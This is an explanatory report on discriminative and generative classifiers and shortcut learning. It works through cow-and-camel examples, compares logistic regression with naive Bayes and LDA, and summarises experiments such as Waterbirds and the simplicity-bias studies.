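# Discriminative classifiers and the features they use to tell classes apart

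## What a discriminative classifier is trained to do

A discriminative classifier is a machine-learning model that learns to predict a category directly from an input, without learning what the inputs in each category look like. Most neural networks that recognise images work this way. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match labels supplied by people. The model can use any property of the input that separates the categories, including properties its designers did not intend. For example, a network that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them does well on ordinary photographs of cows but fails on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the term "shortcut learning".

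Suppose the designers of a program want it to sort photographs into cows and camels. The input, x, is the grid of pixel values. The label, y, is the correct answer, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use. Two features matter here, the shape of the animal and the background, which is either grass or sand. The designers want the program to classify the animals by shape.

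From the pixels the model computes a score f(x), positive for cow and negative for camel, using a set of adjustable numbers called weights. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

P(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The score f(x) is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "cow" to the probability of "camel". In the simplest model of this kind, logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) calls logistic regression discriminative because it connects the features directly to the label's probability. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function but converts the score to a probability in the same way.

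Training also needs a measure of error, which the field calls a loss. The usual choice for two classes is the logistic loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) is the margin, the classifier's score for the correct label. It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and larger when it does so more confidently. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 3.05 at a margin of −3, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training looks for weights that minimise the average loss over the training photographs. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

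The search usually proceeds in small steps. In logistic regression, each step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value times the current prediction error, summed over the training examples (Mitchell, 2020, *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, draft textbook chapter). If grass tends to appear in photographs where the model's probability for "cow" is still too low, the weight on grass goes up. The same rule applies to the weight on a hump.

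No term in the loss refers to the animal's shape. The animal and the ground it stands on are both just parts of the input x, and only the labels reflect what the designers intended. Two models that produce the same scores on the training photographs have the same loss, even if one computes those scores from legs and humps and the other from the colour of the lower third of the picture.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

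Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call a classifier discriminative if it models P(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, or if it maps inputs straight to labels with no probabilities at all. A generative classifier takes a longer route. It learns P(x | y), which describes how inputs are distributed within each class, together with P(y), which says how common each class is. To classify a new input it combines the two by Bayes' rule:

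P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σ P(x | y′) P(y′)

The sum in the denominator is over all possible labels y′. Ng and Jordan describe a model of the joint distribution P(x, y), which is equivalent because P(x, y) = P(x | y)P(y). Mitchell explains that the name "generative" comes from P(x | y), which describes how to produce random examples of a class.

Learning P(x | y) is a much larger task. With n yes-or-no features and two classes, Mitchell counts 2(2ⁿ − 1) separate numbers to estimate if the model assumes nothing about how the features relate, which is more than two billion at n = 30. Practical generative classifiers therefore make assumptions about those relationships. Naive Bayes, the best-known of the older ones, treats the features as independent within each class, which reduces the count to 2n. Ng and Jordan cite Vladimir Vapnik's argument that someone who only needs the labels should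 predict them directly instead of first solving a more general problem, such as learning P(x | y).

For cows and camels, the more general problem of modeling x includes modeling the sky, the fence posts and the angle of the light. A discriminative model's loss changes only when its predictions change. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to this. They write that discriminative learning uses any feature sufficient to tell the classes apart on a given dataset, without modeling what a realistic example looks like or how its features go together. A generative classifier that learned perfectly would not rely on the intended feature instead of the shortcut.

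To see why, fix one input x and let η be the true probability that it shows a cow. If a discriminative model gives "cow" the probability q, its expected logistic loss at that input is

−η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is zero only at q = η, which is the minimum. A model with unlimited data, enough flexibility to output any probability for any input, and a training procedure that reaches the minimum will output the true P(y | x) for every input that can occur. A generative model with the exact P(x | y) and P(y) gives the same probabilities through Bayes' rule, so both models use the background to the same extent.

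According to Mitchell, logistic regression and a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier whose features have the same variance in both classes converge to the same classifier as the training data grow, provided the naive Bayes assumptions hold. When the assumptions fail, they typically converge to different classifiers.

Any difference between generative and discriminative classifiers must therefore come from limited data, wrong assumptions in the model, or the course of training. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that modelling the whole input reduces reliance on backgrounds and similar features in practice. They may well be right, but the advantage must come from one of these three sources.

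The equivalence does not cover inputs whose probability is zero, where P(y | x) is undefined, and this gap matters for shortcuts. If no camel ever stands on grass in the population that supplied the photographs, even unlimited data would not determine what a classifier should output for a camel on grass. A discriminative model will still output some probability there, but that output never affected its training loss, so it depends on the model's assumptions and the path that training took.

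### When the background is the better predictor

In a numerical version of the example, cows and camels are equally common. Shape indicates the right label in 90% of photographs (some animals are half-hidden or face the camera), and background indicates it in 95%. Within each class the two are independent, so a cow whose shape is misleading is as likely to be on grass as any other cow.

Because the features are independent given the class, the log odds are a sum of separate terms. The classes are equally common, so the prior adds nothing. A cow-like shape adds ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in favour of "cow", and grass adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A camel-like shape and sand subtract the same amounts. When the two features agree, the total is 5.14 for "cow" or −5.14 for "camel". When a cow-like shape appears on sand, the total is ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.95/0.05) = −0.75, so the best available answer is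 "camel".

The classifier therefore follows the background in every conflict. The table below lists the four possible cases, and its last column shows how common each would be if the background became independent of the label.

| Shape indicates | Background indicates | Share of photographs | Probability given to the true label | Share once background is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right label | right label | 85.5% | 99.4% | 45% |
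| wrong label | right label | 9.5% | 67.9% | 5% |
| right label | wrong label | 4.5% | 32.1% | 45% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 0.5% | 0.6% | 5% |

The classifier is right in the top two rows and wrong in the bottom two, so its accuracy is 95%. No classifier that uses these two features can do better on this data. A classifier that used shape alone would reach 90%, and most developers would consider it a worse model.

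Adding shape to a classifier that already uses background doesn't improve accuracy, because the combined classifier gives the same answer as a pure background detector in every case. It does reduce the logistic loss, because the model can use shape to set its confidence. Average loss is 0.33 for shape alone, 0.20 for background alone and 0.12 for the two together. Training on this loss will therefore produce a model with a sizeable weight on shape. An inspector who found that weight might be reassured, even though it never changes an answer.

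If the photographs now come from somewhere else, such as a zoo, cows and camels might each stand on grass and sand equally often. The classifier would still rely on the background, so it would be right only half the time, and its average loss would rise to 0.79. A model that gave both animals a probability of one half for every picture would have a lower loss of 0.69. A classifier that used only shape would still be right 90% of the time.

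The classifier was the best possible one for the data it was trained on. A generative classifier would have done no better, because the independence that naive Bayes assumes holds exactly here, so with enough data it arrives at the same values of 2.20 and 2.94. Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same source would only estimate those two values more precisely. Fixing the problem requires changing the data or using outside knowledge about which feature will keep predicting the class.

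Photographs also contain many weak cues, which can outweigh shape together even if none does so alone. If the vegetation and the colour of the sky each indicate the right label 80% of the time, and they too are independent within each class, each contributes 1.39. Their total of 2.77 is enough to outweigh shape whenever both point the other way.

### When the background is only the easier feature

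The explanation so far depends on each feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label. A network may also rely on the background because it is easier to pick up. The background fills most of the picture, and a rough average of colour is enough to identify it, whereas telling a cow's outline from a camel's takes a more complicated computation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term availability for how easily a model can extract a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label.

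The two explanations lead to different predictions if the numbers change. If the background indicates the right label only 85% of the time and shape still does so 90% of the time, the background's contribution falls to ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. This is less than shape's 2.20, so a perfectly fitted classifier of either family follows the animal's shape whenever the two conflict. If a network trained on such photographs follows the background anyway, predictivity cannot be the reason. The network is using a feature that is easier to learn, even though following shape would make it five percentage points more accurate on the kind of data it was trained on.

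Most real cases are less clear-cut because the background both predicts well and is easy to extract. To separate the two effects, Hermann and colleagues build artificial datasets for which they can calculate the optimal classifier. They measure how strongly a network relies on the easier feature and subtract how strongly the optimal classifier relies on it. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, is the reliance that predictivity does not account for. They found this bias in nonlinear networks, sometimes even when the easier feature was less predictive.

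The shape of the logistic loss partly explains how training can favour an easy feature over a better one, even though the loss doesn't reward a feature for being easy. For an example with margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start of training, margins are near 0, so the gradient for every photograph is about 0.5. Suppose the network learns the background first and gives it a score of 2.94. The gradient for each photograph with a matching background falls to 0.05, a tenth of what it was, though the network has learned nothing about animals. Li and colleagues describe the same sequence for discriminative classifiers in general. The model fits the examples where the background is right, the loss on them flattens out, and little signal remains for learning other features. The model then overfits the few examples where the background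 misleads, in effect learning them one by one.

For plain logistic regression, this only slows training. Its average loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and as Mitchell notes, gradient steps will eventually reach the best weights. A deep network has no such guarantee, and in practice developers stop training when accuracy looks good.

In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, several features predicted the class equally well. They trained a small network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules could solve the task: use shape, use location, or count white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned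 to use location, so it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion piece published in The Gradient in 2020, three of the same researchers comment that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. That is true of the data, since both features predicted the label perfectly, so whatever made the network favour location must lie in the network itself or in the way it was trained. A footnote in the original paper points to the architecture, because the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

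The two explanations call for different fixes. If the problem is availability, a different architecture or longer training may help. Neither helps when a classifier follows a background that predicts the class 95% of the time over a shape that predicts it 90% of the time, because that classifier is already optimal.

### Shortcuts, groups and Waterbirds

The term shortcut learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as use in the real world. Earlier researchers had already written about the problem in terms of dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, and psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning.

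The definition depends on two kinds of test. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, usually because someone split one collection at random. Out-of-distribution test data come from changed conditions, such as the stars and moons in new positions. A rule that fails on the training data is not a solution, and one that fits the training data but fails the in-distribution test has overfitted. A shortcut passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution test, and the intended rule passes both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* concludes that in-distribution tests, which most benchmarks use, cannot reveal whether a model has the ability its developers want. One of its examples is BERT, a language model that scored above chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not".

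As Geirhos and colleagues concede, people must judge which rule counts as intended. The intended rule relies on the core feature. This is the feature the designers want the classifier to use, and it stays tied to the label when conditions change. A spurious feature is associated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Many authors use "spurious" and "shortcut" interchangeably. In this report, a spurious feature is a property of the input, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one.

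A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still have high average accuracy, so researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. In the cow and camel example, there are four groups: cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any group. The optimal classifier from the table averages 95%, but it gets every majority photograph right and every minority photograph wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The shape-only classifier scores 90% in all four groups.

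The standard dataset for this kind of measurement is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study backgrounds under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training photographs.

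A test set with the same skew would hold too few of these rare pictures to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore placed half of each kind of bird on land and half on water in the validation and test sets. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes of these sets as 1,199 and 5,794 photographs. To keep the average representative of in-distribution performance, Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy within each group and weight the groups by their shares of the training set. An average computed without this weighting will differ for the same model, so the two can't be compared directly, but worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the weighting.

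Waterbirds differs from the cows and camels because the species fixes the label. A model that could identify every bird would not need the background, and one that learned perfectly from unlimited data would ignore it. Yet when Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network by ERM, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. These figures are compatible with two explanations. The network may have relied on the background because it was easier to learn. Or whatever a network can learn about birds from 4,795 photographs may be less reliable than a background that is right 95% of the time, in which case relying on the background was sensible.

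## Logistic regression and naive Bayes compared on the same data

Researchers have compared discriminative and generative classifiers since at least the 1970s. Much of that work uses linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The weights show directly how much each feature counts. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data can weight a feature very differently because they set the weights in different ways.

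### Three ways to set a weight

Logistic regression computes the log odds as

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βₖxₖ

and adjusts all the weights βₖ together until the logistic loss is as low as possible. Naive Bayes computes them as

f(x) = ln [P(y = +1) / P(y = −1)] + Σ ln [P(xₖ | y = +1) / P(xₖ | y = −1)]

The log odds in the cow and camel example were a sum of such terms, each depending on only one feature. With yes-or-no features, training means counting how often each value occurs in each class. The score is still linear, because a term with only two values can be written as a weight times the feature plus a constant.

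Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is an older generative method for continuous features. It models each class as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud of points. The two clouds have different means, μ₊ and μ₋, but share one covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Bayes' rule then gives

f(x) = wᵀx + b, with w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where b is a constant. If the features don't vary together, S is diagonal, and each weight is the difference between the feature's two means divided by its variance. That special case is naive Bayes for Gaussian features with equal variances in both classes. Otherwise S⁻¹ makes every weight depend on the other features too.

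When two features each have variance 1 within a class and a correlation of ρ, LDA gives the first a weight of (d₁ − ρd₂)/(1 − ρ²), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between their class means. For example, the average greenness of the ground might differ by 2 between pictures of cows and camels. The brightness of the picture might be the same on average for both animals but have a correlation of 0.5 with greenness within each class, because bright light makes everything look greener. Naive Bayes gives greenness a weight of 2 and brightness a weight of 0, because brightness alone doesn't help tell the animals apart. LDA gives them weights of 2.67 and −1.33, which in effect corrects the greenness reading for the light. If the classes are equally common, this correction lowers the error from 15.9% to 12.4%.

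Given enough data, logistic regression would learn the same weights as LDA here. Its weight on a feature reflects what the feature adds to the other features' information about the class, whereas naive Bayes weights each feature by what it indicates on its own.

### When the same evidence appears twice

The difference matters most when features carry the same information. Suppose the animal's shape contributes 3 units of log odds and the background contributes 2, and the two are independent within each class. Shape then indicates the right label in 95.3% of photographs and background in 88.1%. For a cow on sand, the log odds of "cow" are 3 − 2 = 1, so "cow" is the best answer.

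Now suppose the dataset records the background twice, once from the left half of the picture and once from the right, and the two readings always agree. The second reading adds no evidence, but naive Bayes counts it in full. The cow on sand now scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so naive Bayes labels it a camel. The background outweighs the shape whenever the two conflict, so accuracy drops to 88.1%, the same as using the background alone. More photographs would not help, because naive Bayes already has the right proportions for each reading. The error comes from adding the two readings' scores as if the readings were independent.

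In logistic regression, only the sum of the two background weights affects the score, and the loss is lowest when that sum is 2. If both weights start at the same value, each training step changes them equally, so both end at 1. The cow on sand then scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and accuracy stays at 95.3%.

LDA also avoids the double counting, although it is generative. For two features with variance 1, correlation ρ and the same difference d between class means, the formula above gives each a weight of d/(1 + ρ). This weight is d when the features are uncorrelated and approaches d/2 as they become copies. With exact copies, S has no inverse, so one of them must be removed. The double counting in naive Bayes therefore comes from its independence assumption, which generative models don't have to make.

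*Discriminative classification with generative features* proposes a hybrid that keeps the naive Bayes terms but uses logistic regression to fit a weight for each one. Ordinary naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight equals one. In the example, the hybrid would give the two background terms weights that sum to one, so it would count the background once.

Double counting makes naive Bayes rely too much on whatever the data repeat, which would be the animal's shape if the data repeated that. Photographs tend to repeat the background, since a field of grass covers thousands of pixels that provide mostly the same evidence. A naive Bayes classifier working on pixels could therefore rely on the background even where a discriminative classifier relied on the animal.

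### Two regimes of performance

In 1975, Bradley Efron compared LDA with logistic regression under conditions where LDA's Gaussian assumptions hold exactly. Both methods then converge to the best possible classifier and differ only in how fast they do so. Their excess error, which is the expected error minus the lowest achievable error, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Efron found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA, so it needs one and a half to two times as many examples to get equally close to the optimum. LDA is more efficient because it also learns from the distribution of the inputs, which logistic regression does not use.

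According to Ng and Jordan, most researchers by 2001 thought discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable to generative ones, partly because Vapnik had advised predicting the labels directly. Ng and Jordan tested this view on naive Bayes and logistic regression, which they treat as a matched pair because both produce linear classifiers.

The first comparison is of asymptotic error, the error each method would have with unlimited data. Logistic regression's asymptotic error is no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it converges to the error of the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes converges to a linear classifier that may not be the best. The gap can be large, as with the repeated background, where logistic regression has an error of 4.7% and naive Bayes has an error of 11.9%.

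Ng and Jordan then ask how many examples each method needs to come close to its own asymptotic error. With n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n.

The proof starts from the fact that naive Bayes estimates each of its 2n proportions separately. A standard inequality bounds the chance that any one estimate from N examples is off by more than ε at 2e^(−2ε²N). The chance that at least one of them is off is then at most 4n·e^(−2ε²N). To keep that below δ, each class needs

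N ≥ ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

When ε and δ are both 0.05, 30 features require about 1,560 examples per class, and 30,000 features require about 2,940, which is less than twice as many.

Even accurate proportions can produce wrong predictions, because the score adds up n terms and their errors can add up too. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires most examples to have scores far from zero, so that small errors rarely change the predicted class. They show that the average size of the score grows in proportion to n if a fixed share of the features carry information about the class. Scores also must not vary too widely around that average, which is easiest to guarantee when the features are independent within each class. If most features are irrelevant or largely repeat each other, the logarithmic result may not hold.

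Together the two claims imply that naive Bayes will do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones, a pattern that Ng and Jordan call two regimes of performance. They tested for it on 15 datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. The tasks included telling handwritten 0s from 1s and predicting whether Boston house prices were above the median. For each training-set size, up to a few hundred examples, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Most of the datasets showed the expected pattern. In a few, mainly very small ones, logistic regression never matched the accuracy of naive Bayes.

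When one linear boundary separates a small training set perfectly, many others do too. Ng and Jordan had logistic regression pick one of them at random, which probably favoured naive Bayes. They acknowledge that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, often improves logistic regression, but they left it out because it changes the family of models and would have made the comparison less clear.

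### Is naive Bayes the right opponent?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, object that logistic regression and naive Bayes are not well matched, because only naive Bayes assumes independence. They consider it worth also comparing logistic regression to LDA with a full covariance matrix, which has the same linear form and, like logistic regression, doesn't assume independence. They argue that a result about naive Bayes may not carry over to generative classifiers in general.

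Xue and Titterington repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets. The two regimes appeared in all eight continuous datasets when the generative classifier was LDA with a diagonal covariance matrix, and in six of them with a full covariance matrix. When naive Bayes was compared with logistic regression on the seven discrete datasets, the regimes appeared in three. By their count, the original plots were no clearer, since logistic regression failed to come out ahead in two of the continuous datasets and four of the discrete ones.

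These counts may even overstate the support for the claim. Xue and Titterington ran each comparison with and without a step that discards less useful features. Where the results differed, they show the results with the step, which fitted the claim better. However, they leave out training sets with fewer examples than features, where naive Bayes should have its greatest advantage.

They also created 16 artificial datasets. When the data met LDA's assumptions, the matching version of LDA did at least as well as logistic regression at every training size they tried, up to about 200 examples, so there was no crossover. When the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression generally did better, especially with more examples, and LDA had no convincing advantage with few examples. These results are good evidence that the two regimes are not universal. But they provide little evidence about the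 logarithm, because every artificial dataset had only two features and the theorem concerns what happens as the number of features grows.

Ng and Jordan had already explained why Efron found a much smaller advantage than they did. Efron's LDA used a full covariance matrix. With n features, an estimate of that matrix from fewer than about n examples has no inverse, so full LDA can't learn from log n examples. Naive Bayes can learn from so few because it assumes the features are independent and estimates each one separately. The same assumption makes it count repeated evidence twice. A generative classifier without the assumption avoids the double counting but needs more examples.

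More recent simulations in *Discriminative classification with generative features* show another way the choice of pair matters. With 32 features and Gaussian data, naive Bayes seemed to settle at a lower error than logistic regression, the reverse of the usual order. The likely reason is that this version of naive Bayes could fit a separate variance for each class, which gives it a curved boundary. Ng and Jordan's theorem concerns linear classifiers, so this result doesn't contradict it. The paper's hybrid did better than both once the training sets were large. It also often did so on seven real datasets, six of which came from Ng and Jordan's collection.

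### Features from pretrained networks

All these experiments used small tables of data with features chosen by people. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the comparison on features that a neural network has learned. Developers often take a large network that someone else has trained, leave its weights unchanged, and train only a linear classifier on its output. This procedure, called linear evaluation, normally uses logistic regression.

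Zheng and colleagues extend the theory from two classes to any fixed number. They also repair a weakness in the original proof, which assumed that logistic regression minimises the number of training mistakes, when in practice it minimises the logistic loss. They show that, apart from correction terms, the excess error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. The number of examples needed still grows with log n for naive Bayes and with n for logistic regression, provided a linear classifier on these features can get close to the lowest possible loss.

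Zheng and colleagues used seven pretrained vision networks and two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR10 with 10 categories and CIFAR100 with 100. They varied the number of training photographs and averaged the test error over five random samples at each size. Naive Bayes approached its own asymptotic error faster than logistic regression did in all 14 combinations of network and collection. But the two regimes appeared in only about half of the combinations, mostly with networks originally trained with labels or captions.

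The two results are compatible because the theorem covers only how fast a classifier's error converges, not how low it gets. Naive Bayes can converge quickly to a high error, and if that error is high enough, logistic regression will be more accurate from the start.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions produces features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, which would help naive Bayes. Their measurements give mixed support for this. The two networks with the largest minimum within-class variance, MAE and SimMIM, learned from images alone. ViT learned from labels and showed the two regimes, but its separation between classes was the second smallest of the seven networks.

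### Transformers trained on text

Modern language models can be generative classifiers without assuming independence. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) test several kinds, all built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In their autoregressive classifier, a candidate label comes before the text, and the model assigns each word a probability based on the label and all the words before it. The product of these probabilities is P(x | y). The classifier repeats the calculation for every label and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

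This removes the cause of the double counting. If a phrase always appears twice, the second copy has probability 1 given the first under both labels, so it adds ln(1/1) = 0 to the score. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would count the evidence once, as logistic regression does.

Kasa and colleagues compared five approaches. The discriminative one is an encoder, which turns the whole text into a list of numbers and predicts the label from them. The other four are the autoregressive classifier, a variant that puts the label after the text, a diffusion model that learns to restore masked-out text, and a masked language model that fills in missing words. The masked model classifies a text by filling in the blank in "The label is ___". They call it pseudo-generative because it never models P(x | y) explicitly.

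They trained every model from scratch on nine datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets. Training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full dataset, which had 120,000 examples in the largest case. They used three network sizes and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs. They scored the models by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighted by class size. A class's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right.

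| Network size | With few training examples | With the full data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | all approaches near chance | encoder best |
| 6 layers | diffusion model best | encoder ahead of diffusion model |
| 12 layers | autoregressive and diffusion models ahead of encoder | masked language model best |

The old pattern appears between the diffusion model and the encoder at six layers. It disappears at one layer, where the generative models hardly learn. A plausible reason is that modelling text takes more capacity than predicting a label, and a one-layer network has little capacity.

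At 12 layers, the discriminative encoder no longer performs best with plentiful data, contrary to the usual expectation. But the masked model that outperforms it combines both approaches, learning about the text in general while still predicting the label directly from the text. It also trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with the encoder's 30, which may explain some of its advantage. Most text classifiers now start from pretrained weights, but none of these models did, so the ranking could be different in practice.

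### What the error rates leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons measure in-distribution error. Ng and Jordan, and later Xue and Titterington, split each dataset at random. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold when the data change.

At 12 layers, randomly deleting about 51% of the words lowered the encoder's score by 10%. The same drop took 38% deletion for the autoregressive model and 54% for the diffusion model. This tests how well the models cope with damaged text, but random deletion removes core and spurious words alike, so it can't show which of them a classifier relies on.

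A classifier may even achieve a lower error in such a comparison by relying more on a shortcut, as in the cow and camel example. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues later measured the worst-group accuracy of text classifiers in *Generative vs Discriminative?* and found that generative training does not by itself prevent classifiers from using shortcuts.

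## Digits joined to photographs: which of two predictive features is learned

The weights of a deep network, unlike those of a linear classifier, don't directly show how much each feature counts, because there are too many of them and few correspond to anything a person would call a feature. Researchers find out which features the network uses by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. This is easiest when they have built the images themselves and know which features predict the label.

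Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by joining a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, one above the other. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. The digits came from the standard MNIST collection and the photographs from CIFAR10. Either part alone is enough to determine the label. The photographs are harder to classify than the digits, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

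To test whether a network used the digit, Shah and colleagues kept each test photograph and its label but replaced the digit with one drawn at random, so that only the photograph still predicted the label. They then did the reverse, keeping the digit and replacing the photograph. They scored the results by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a network's scores separate the two classes. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and scores unrelated to the label give about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

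The test covered four networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Every network's AUC stayed at 1.00 with random photographs but fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 with random digits. Two other versions of the dataset, one with the digits 1 and 4 and one with airplanes and ships, gave the same result. The networks had learned to classify by the digit and made no use of the photograph.

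Joining the digits to random photographs also left the distribution of the networks' confidence scores almost unchanged. The networks were about as confident when a 0 was joined to a truck as when it was joined to a car, so a developer who relied on low confidence to flag unusual images would get no warning.

### Features graded by complexity

Researchers call this pattern simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity by the rule needed to separate the classes with it, and they built artificial datasets in which each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, one class has values above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a slab feature, the classes alternate in bands along the number line. Five bands require four thresholds, and seven require six.

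Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the linear feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, while randomising all 49 others at once left it at 1.00. On another dataset, with one five-band feature and 49 seven-band features, the networks used only the five-band feature, although they had not used five-band features when a linear one was present.

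The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature and kept the same number of examples, the networks used the others and reached 100% accuracy. The bias towards the simple feature persisted when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one, and across three optimisers, four activation functions and two common forms of regularisation.

In the experiments so far, learning a second feature could not improve a network's accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature less reliable. For 10% of examples, its value fell in a middle range that carried no information about the label, so a network using only this feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The 49 seven-band features still predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six sizes reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, and randomising the linear feature lowered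 that to 50%. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because for each size Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of training settings and chose the one with the best validation accuracy. When they removed the linear feature, networks of the same sizes reached nearly 100%.

This result is stronger than the one with stars and moons, where every available rule was equally accurate. Here, learning the easier rule lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

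Combining several networks does not necessarily improve accuracy. In another experiment, noise in the linear feature limited accuracy to 75%. Ensembles of up to ten separately trained networks also stayed at 75%, because every network had learned the same feature and made the same mistakes.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) provide some theory for these results in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They consider data whose features are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and the others require nonlinear rules. They prove that a trained network with one hidden layer relies on the linear feature alone, however many others there are. The proof covers infinitely wide networks and assumes that training converges, along with other technical conditions. They also trained networks on real photographs,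 including Waterbirds. These networks depended on only a few directions in the input space, although a separate model could classify accurately with those directions removed.

A network's initial weights also affect which feature it learns. Shah and colleagues took a network that already used seven-band features and trained it further on data that included a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the seven-band ones, so having already learned a complex feature weakened the bias toward the simple one without removing it. When they mixed the network's weights half and half with random ones before the further training, it ended up using only the linear feature.

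### Four cues that predict equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared features that are more familiar from real pictures than bands on a number line, using simple drawings of squares, ellipses and similar figures. Each of three classes had its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so any one of these four cues was enough to predict the label.

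The test drawings mixed the cues, for example the colour of one class with the shape of another. Scimeca and colleagues scored the same predictions four times, each time counting the class indicated by a different cue as correct. A network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other three cues.

Scimeca and colleagues tested a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored at chance for the other cues. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When they left colour out, size became the main cue. Results varied little over ten runs with different starting weights.

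A repeat of the experiment used photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but no cue dominated the way colour had in the original experiment. The three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, which suggests that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue was. They labelled the drawings by one cue at a time and looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit the training labels with less than 1% error.

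| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

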